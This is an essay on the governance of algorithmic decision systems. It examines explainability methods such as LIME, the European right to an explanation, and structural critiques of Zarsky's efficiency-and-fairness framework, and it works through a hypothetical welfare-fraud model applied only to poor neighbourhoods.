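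US credit law mostly serves to explain decisions rather than verify them. A lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and official guidance advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. Taylor imagined an applicant who falls one point short in a system that adds up points for eight factors. A better result on any of the eight would have changed the decision, so a lender that lists four has chosen them arbitrarily. The applicant would learn more from being told how the system works and that she missed by one point.

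Computer scientists have developed ways of extracting such reasons from models too complex to read. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced a well-known one, LIME, in a 2016 paper that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Transparency and Interpretability*. Suppose an analyst wants to know why a model flagged a certain return. LIME generates many variants of the return by dropping some of its features at random, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these outputs, giving most importance to the variants closest to the real return.

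LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*), where *f* is the complex model, *π* measures how close a variant is to the original case, *L* is the mismatch between *f* and *g* near that case, and *Ω* is the complexity of *g*. The analyst gets a short list of features with their weights.

This list describes the model's behaviour only for one return and small variations of it. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that a feature that matters for these may not matter for other returns. Selbst and Barocas fear that people will still assume the reasons for one decision hold for similar cases.

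Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, are harsher, calling explainable AI "fool's gold" for policymakers who want transparency. They recommend interpretable models in suitable cases, and admit that these may be less accurate. Zarsky had accepted much the same trade-off ten years earlier, when he asked for patterns that officials could understand. The loss of accuracy varies, however, and Selbst and Barocas note that removing weak variables can make a model both simpler and more accurate, because weak relationships are often accidents of the training data.

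### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The law professor Margot Kaminski, whose review of the dispute Selbst and Barocas cite, argued in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019) that it did.

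The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

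The ruling separates recipients much as Zarsky did, but it gives the affected person considerably more than his blueprint would. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides a related right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of such a system, and the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

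Telling people what would have changed a decision does more to help them get a different result next time than to help them contest the decision. A customer who learns that a higher income would have got her the contract knows what to aim for, but not whether the company was right to set the threshold where it did. Selbst and Barocas observe that this kind of explanation treats the rules as fixed and leaves people to adapt to them. To contest the decision, she would probably need to know more of the logic behind it.

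Even then, a customer sees only her own case and cannot tell whether the system treats women or minorities worse. Kaminski argued in *Binary Governance* (2019) that individual rights therefore need to be combined with oversight of whole systems. Oversight can detect errors and bias across many cases, while individual rights respect a person's dignity and let her demand a justification. This fits Zarsky's advice to decide separately what each recipient should get, but it would not let a government inform only the inspector and tell the taxpayer nothing.

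### From a description to a justification

Experts can compare the rules of an understandable model with what they know. Selbst and Barocas describe a medical model, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the hospital records because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier and received more intensive treatment. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent home the people who most needed care. Doctors could spot the mistake because they already knew how asthma affects the lungs.

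Intuition works well for a case like this but badly for a relationship that is merely strange. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer, the doctors would not have known whether the link was an error or a discovery. Excluding every relationship that has no plausible explanation would discard much of the value of machine learning, which lies in finding patterns that people miss. But accepting them all would let through patterns that may be accidental or discriminatory.

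Knowing what the parts of a neural network do would not solve this problem either. Suppose researchers could identify one unit in the tax agency's model that responds to charitable giving and another that responds to income from abroad. They would still have to work out how these units combined to flag a particular return. Even once they knew exactly how the model flagged it, they would not have a reason why giving to charity should count against anybody.

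Selbst and Barocas therefore want institutions to document the aims and constraints that the developers started from, how these shaped the model, and how people use its output. Inspecting the model itself may not reveal these choices. For example, a lender that wants to avoid defaults will predict something different from one that wants to maximise profit. One lender may automatically reject everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 50%, while another has loan officers look at all applicants between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could use a perfectly accurate model to find people who will accept excessive interest rates.

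The institution could publish this record as an impact statement, or a court could obtain it in a lawsuit. But because the institution writes the record, it could make up respectable reasons later. Commitments would help a little. A lender that had to publish a commitment to each document when it made the choice could not rewrite the document after being sued, although it could still have lied in the first version.

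Zarsky had already conceded much of this criticism. His remark about the string of parameters shows that he did not assume disclosure produces understanding, and he anticipated the worry about invented stories when he declined to require a causal theory. The follow-up studies he asked for could also test a strange pattern without relying on intuition.

But good results do not fully justify using a pattern. Suppose the agency finds that charitable giving predicts evasion, its officials fully understand the pattern, and follow-up studies confirm it. Zarsky's blueprint would let the agency use the pattern and keep it secret. Selbst and Barocas would also want to know why the agency chose to look at donations, which alternatives it rejected, and whether the extra revenue was worth the burden on honest donors. Neither the taxpayer nor an inspector with the source code and error rates could answer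 those questions.

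## Whether efficiency and fairness leave out power and legitimacy

Suppose the tax agency could justify every choice it made in building its model. A critic might still object that contractors made those choices when the legislature should have, or that the agency chases waiters' undeclared tips and leaves offshore accounts alone. Both complaints are forms of the structural criticism, the objection that a framework judges single decisions or systems and misses the institutions and inequalities behind them. Applied to Zarsky's 2016 grid, the argument has four steps:

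1. The grid sorts problems by what is wrong with the decisions (inefficiency or unfairness) and by the attribute of the system that makes this worse (automation or opacity).
2. Some wrongs lie elsewhere, in who has the authority to decide or in the institution that uses the system.
3. These wrongs can persist when the decisions are accurate, even-handed between groups and open to inspection.
4. The grid therefore misses them or puts them under the wrong heading.

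Misclassifying an objection matters because it suggests the wrong remedy. If people object that a private contractor's software decides who gets disability benefits, reformers who treat this as a problem of opacity will ask for the code. The contractor will still decide who gets benefits after they have it.

### Disclosure without power

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, challenge the assumption that anyone who can see a system also knows how it works and can govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. One is that transparency can be disconnected from power, because making information public changes nothing unless somebody is able and willing to act on it. They suggest examining the people and institutions connected to a system as well as its inner workings.

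They criticise the ideal of transparency in general, not Zarsky's grid, and their argument applies more to his 2013 work. He had already partly accepted the point there by admitting that public shame does not always work. But his blueprint still relies on experts telling the public about any hidden agenda in the code, which helps only if the public can then make the agency change the code.

Waldman (2019), in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, names Zarsky once, in a list of writers who want to control algorithms through procedure. The list also includes Citron, Kroll, Kaminski, and Selbst and Barocas. Waldman cites Zarsky's 2013 chapter for the idea that people have a right to "understand why" a system decided against them, not for the grid. The citation makes Zarsky sound more supportive of disclosure than he was, since his blueprint would keep the patterns secret.

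Waldman's argument starts with the engineers who turn policy into code. If a law tells officials to be lenient in cases of hardship, for example, an engineer has to define hardship in terms a computer can process. Waldman argues that this lets engineers and their employers choose winners and losers while presenting their work as neutral. He quotes a programmer who told two researchers that "it's not our job to figure out if it's right or not". He attributes the spread of these systems to neoliberal managerialism, a way of running companies and governments that puts efficiency and market freedom above other values.

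One reason he thinks procedural safeguards will fail in this setting is that companies can use them to serve their own interests. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found this when she studied how US employers responded to the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers introduced ineffective training and set up diversity offices with little power, and judges came to accept these as signs of compliance. A company could likewise use an assessment of its algorithm's impact as a paper trail to defend itself.

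Procedure can also make an unjust arrangement look acceptable. Waldman takes this point from the legal scholar Paul Butler, who wrote about *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 Supreme Court case that gave poor defendants a right to a lawyer. Butler argued that the right made criminal justice look impartial and discouraged people from asking why the system is biased against the poor.

Waldman's evidence comes from other areas of law, but the market for hiring software offers some direct support for his argument. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2025) reports that vendors advertise the bias audits their products have passed. As far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance at all. When German journalists tested one video-interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background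 raised the candidate's score.

Narayanan also gives reasons to doubt Waldman's pessimism about procedure. He says it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms. He also attributes many harms to a lack of procedure, especially of explanations and appeals in individual cases. In the Netherlands, the whole cabinet resigned in 2021 over a scandal caused by the use of an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud. A working right of appeal might have exposed the errors much sooner.

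### Whether to use a system at all

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) separate legitimacy from fairness between groups in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. They use legitimacy to mean whether an institution is morally justified in using an automated system for a given purpose at all, and they want this settled first. For example, making facial analysis equally accurate for every race does not answer the objection that governments use it to oppress people. They cite Zarsky only for his article with Bambauer on gaming.

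Their chapter nevertheless undermines one of his arguments. Zarsky thought a credit formula should be compared with the bank clerk it replaced. In response to such comparisons, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that institutions seldom leave important decisions to one person. Because individuals are biased and inconsistent, institutions also rely on written rules, superiors and ways to challenge a decision. If the bank drops these protections when it installs the software, the formula can be a worse way to treat customers even if it is more accurate than the clerk.

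They also divide automation, a single attribute in Zarsky's grid, into three types. Software can apply rules that people wrote, imitate people's past judgements, or derive new rules by finding what predicts a chosen outcome. Derived rules change what people deliberate about. An admissions committee normally argues over how much weight to give to grades, hardship or leadership. If it uses a predictive model, it argues mainly over which outcome to predict, such as an applicant's future grades, and the data determine the weights.

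A dispute over what an algorithm should predict is easy to misclassify. The chapter discusses a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that a healthcare system used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit because it predicted costs, and Black patients had cost less to treat than equally sick white patients. The usual explanation is that cost was a poor proxy for medical need, and that a better proxy would fix the problem. But the healthcare system may simply have wanted to save money, in which case the developers chose a suitable target and the goal itself was wrong. Anyone using Zarsky's grid would record an unfair effect on a protected group in both cases.

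Narayanan applies a similar test to COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of White defendants. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if the rates had been equal. Courts that detain people based on a prediction would still be locking them up for crimes they have not committed.

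He never mentions Zarsky, and he mainly criticises definitions of fairness that compare how one system treats different groups. Zarsky's idea of fairness is broader because it also includes arbitrariness and autonomy. Someone whom a court detains on the basis of a prediction could complain on either of those grounds.

Two of his points do apply to the grid. One is that harm can build up across systems. Employers use automated interviews and personality games mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build such tools. Even if each product treats its own applicants alike, the indignity of being screened this way falls mainly on poorer people.

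The other point is about who should settle a dispute over values. In 2016 an investigation found that White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods for efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates past inequality, but thinks that no definition of fairness can establish how much of that inequality Amazon must repair. He would leave that question to democratic politics, including efforts to change public opinion.

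### Danaher's map and his argument about rule by algorithm

Danaher has used the grid and also made a separate argument about legitimacy. In his January 2016 post for the IEET, he uses the grid to map objections and reads fairness broadly, to include how a process treats people as well as its results for different groups. For the objections from autonomy, he refers readers to his work on "algocracy", or rule by algorithm.

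In *The Threat of Algocracy*, published the same year, Danaher sets aside privacy and data protection and asks whether algorithms threaten the legitimacy of public decisions. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, rule by those who know most. Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. Danaher argues similarly that even if algorithms produce better decisions, citizens who cannot understand those decisions or take part in them have reason to reject their authority.

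He considers two responses. Governments could resist algorithms by keeping them out of public decisions and giving up some of their benefits, or accommodate them by finding ways for people to follow and influence what they do. He doubts that either response would succeed without putting other valuable things at risk.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. Volkov doubts that algorithms are bound by such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers may not carry over to them. This is a serious problem for an argument about government by algorithm, but it matters less for a tax or welfare agency, because the officials who choose and run the system still have obligations.

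Much of Danaher's argument fits into Zarsky's grid, since opacity stops people from understanding a decision and automation stops them from taking part in it. But Zarsky uses autonomy to mean the autonomy of the person the system judges, and a citizen whom no algorithm has ever judged could still object that the government has no right to rule this way.

### What Zarsky can reply

Zarsky's best reply is that his critics read "fairness" too narrowly. His version includes unequal treatment and the loss of any meaningful part in a decision, which are often what people mean when they complain about power. He can also point out that the abstract of *The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions* limits the analysis to "a specific subset of the overall discussion", which excuses some omissions. But the same abstract offers policymakers a "comprehensive framework" and suggests that the problems most likely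 reduce to efficiency and fairness, so a problem that fits neither category would still count against the framework.

Zarsky had also discussed discrimination at more length in *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* (2014), a response to Citron and Pasquale's *The Scored Society*. He separates harm to groups that discrimination law protects from harm to anyone else. The first kind includes disparate impact, where a rule that does not mention race or sex still harms one group more than others. He generally finds the second kind relatively easy to resolve. He concludes that scoring raises many concerns about discrimination but that society should not abandon it, because scoring done properly might even reduce discrimination.

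Citron and Pasquale replied that discrimination was only one of many grounds for their critique, which also drew on social theory and political economy. They added that existing legal doctrines might not be able to handle the problems and that new law might be needed. Zarsky had therefore encountered a version of the structural criticism before the grid appeared, and he answers only part of it in his article on discrimination.

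Zarsky's confidence about unprotected groups is also open to doubt. *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data* (Madden, Gilman and colleagues, 2017) examined predictions in hiring, college admissions and policing, and found that US law does little to protect low-income people from digital discrimination.

### A fraud model for poor neighbourhoods

A hypothetical case helps separate the two sides. A city pays welfare to 20,000 households, half of them in poor neighbourhoods, and 2% of each half cheat. Its model catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest households, with the same rates for every racial group. The city publishes the model's code, data sources and error rates, but runs it only in the poor neighbourhoods.

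There the model flags 160 of the 200 cheats and 98 of the 9,800 honest households. Elsewhere it flags nobody, although another 200 households are cheating. An auditor who compares error rates among the households the model scores will find nothing wrong, which is the blind spot Narayanan describes. The grid is less restrictive than such an audit, and it has a place for several objections:

| Objection | Place in the grid | Fit |
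|---|---|---|
| Cheats elsewhere know that they are safe | Efficiency | Good, but it concerns the city's money, not the residents |
| Only poor neighbourhoods suffer mistaken investigations | Fairness: transfers of wealth | Good if the boundary follows race, weaker if it follows only income |
| Similar households get different treatment | Fairness: arbitrariness | Partial, because everyone knows the reason |
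| Residents cannot refuse to be scored | Fairness: autonomy | Good, but it would apply equally to a citywide model |
| The wrong people drew the boundary | None | None |

So someone using Zarsky's grid can say that the city treats poor neighbourhoods unfairly. But the grid's two attributes, opacity and automation, explain little of this unfairness, because the model is not opaque and officials with paper files could have confined their investigations to the same streets.

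If the city now ran the model everywhere, the inequality between neighbourhoods would disappear, but a critic could still ask why the city watches welfare recipients so closely and not, for example, landlords who evade tax. The grid is of little help in assessing this complaint, because the critic is comparing the model with an investigation that the city never set up.

Or suppose the boundary stays. An elected council might have drawn it after hearings at which residents spoke, or a contractor's engineer might have drawn it because the records for those streets were easiest to obtain. The model flags the same households either way, with the same automation and the same disclosure, so both cases have the same place in the grid. Yet residents have an extra complaint against the engineer, who had no authority to decide whom the city should investigate. Zarsky could call this a harm to autonomy,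 but if autonomy includes a say in every rule, it will cover almost any political grievance.

The structural criticism is therefore right about authority. The grid's fairness concerns still matter, because a council with every right to decide could vote to target the poor. Publishing the boundary would not necessarily help the residents. It would give them something to protest about, but the officials would have no reason to feel ashamed if most voters lived elsewhere and approved.

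Waldman's remedy may not work here either. He wants independent experts to test systems against values such as equality and block those that fail. His leading example is Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender and found the most errors for darker-skinned women. The city's model would pass a test of that kind. Auditors would find the problem only if they examined where the city runs the model as well as how it performs, which Waldman's call for "sociotechnical" analysis would allow.
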